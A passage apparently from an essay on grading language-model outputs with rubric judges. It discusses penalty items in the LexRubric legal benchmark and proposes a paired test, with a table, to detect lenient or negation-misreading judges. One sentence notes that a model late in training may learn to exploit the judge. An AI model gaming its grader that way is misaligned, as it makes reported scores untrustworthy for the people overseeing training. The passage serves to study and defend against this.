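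*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese legal benchmark, already penalizes false assertions. Legal experts wrote its 12,337 criteria for 649 questions, with weights from −10 to 10. One exam question asks whether a man named Qian commits fraud when he finds a wrongly delivered parcel at his door, believes it is his own, and later refuses to give back the flying disc inside. A response earns 7 points for saying that he doesn't and loses 5 if it identifies his refusal as fraud. If the judge applies both items correctly, answering that he doesn't commit fraud raises the expected score only when the policy gives that answer a probability above 5/12, or about 42%.

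Much of the judge's instructions concerns the negative items. The judge must decide whether the response matches the description, not whether the response is good, and so should return "false" when a good answer avoids the fault. The worked examples include a concise response to which the criterion "the expression is verbose" doesn't apply. The judge is also told to ignore any mention, in a fault's description, of what a good answer would do. A final line indicates whether the item is negative.

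I think most of the judge's instructions are sensible, but I have two reservations. First, if an item has several parts, the judge may return "true" only when all of them hold, so a response that makes only some of the errors in a negative item goes unpenalized. Each negative item should therefore contain one false claim. Second, telling the judge which items carry penalties could make it lenient in a way that wording can't correct. The judge matched legal experts on 79.36% of items, but that figure combines positive and negative items, so it doesn't settle whether the instructions work.

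A developer can check whether a judge applies negative items correctly with a small test. For an item that names a false statement, a language model can insert that statement into a sound response. The correct verdicts for the original and altered responses are then known without expert labelling. The judge grades both responses under the fault wording and again under the avoidance wording.

| Response | "States the falsehood" | "Avoids the falsehood" |
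|---|---|---|
| Contains the false statement | Yes | No |
| Doesn't contain it | No | Yes |

The table gives the correct answers, and the pattern of a judge's mistakes shows what is wrong with it. Too many "yes" answers across the four cells would mean that the judge leans toward "yes", which a balanced key can offset. If the mistakes are mainly in the top row, with the judge answering "no" on the left and "yes" on the right, it is too lenient, and the developer needs a different judge or stricter instructions. Mistakes only in the right-hand column would suggest that the judge misreads the negative wording. Testing a third response, which mentions the falsehood in order to correct it, would show whether the judge matches only by topic.

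*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each checklist item. These error rates are more useful than an overall agreement rate, which can stay high even if the judge does well only on the presence items. The developer should also repeat the test on responses from late in training, when the model has had time to learn to exploit the judge.

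Asking a judge both ways can correct a bias as well as detect it. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed rating scales so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and changed nothing else. In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, this changed the verdicts noticeably more than repeating the question did. On a set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when asked again, but 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from the two directions, and found that this made scores depend less on the choice of scale without reducing agreement with human ratings.

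One could do the same for a false item by averaging the verdict on "states the falsehood" with the opposite of the verdict on "avoids the falsehood", much as Hill and Roberts averaged the two versions of a survey question. This would require two judgments per item instead of one, and the second version brings back the negative wording that judges may misread. For most rubrics it seems better to ask both ways on a sample, throw out or rewrite the items on which the answers conflict, and train with the affirmative wording.
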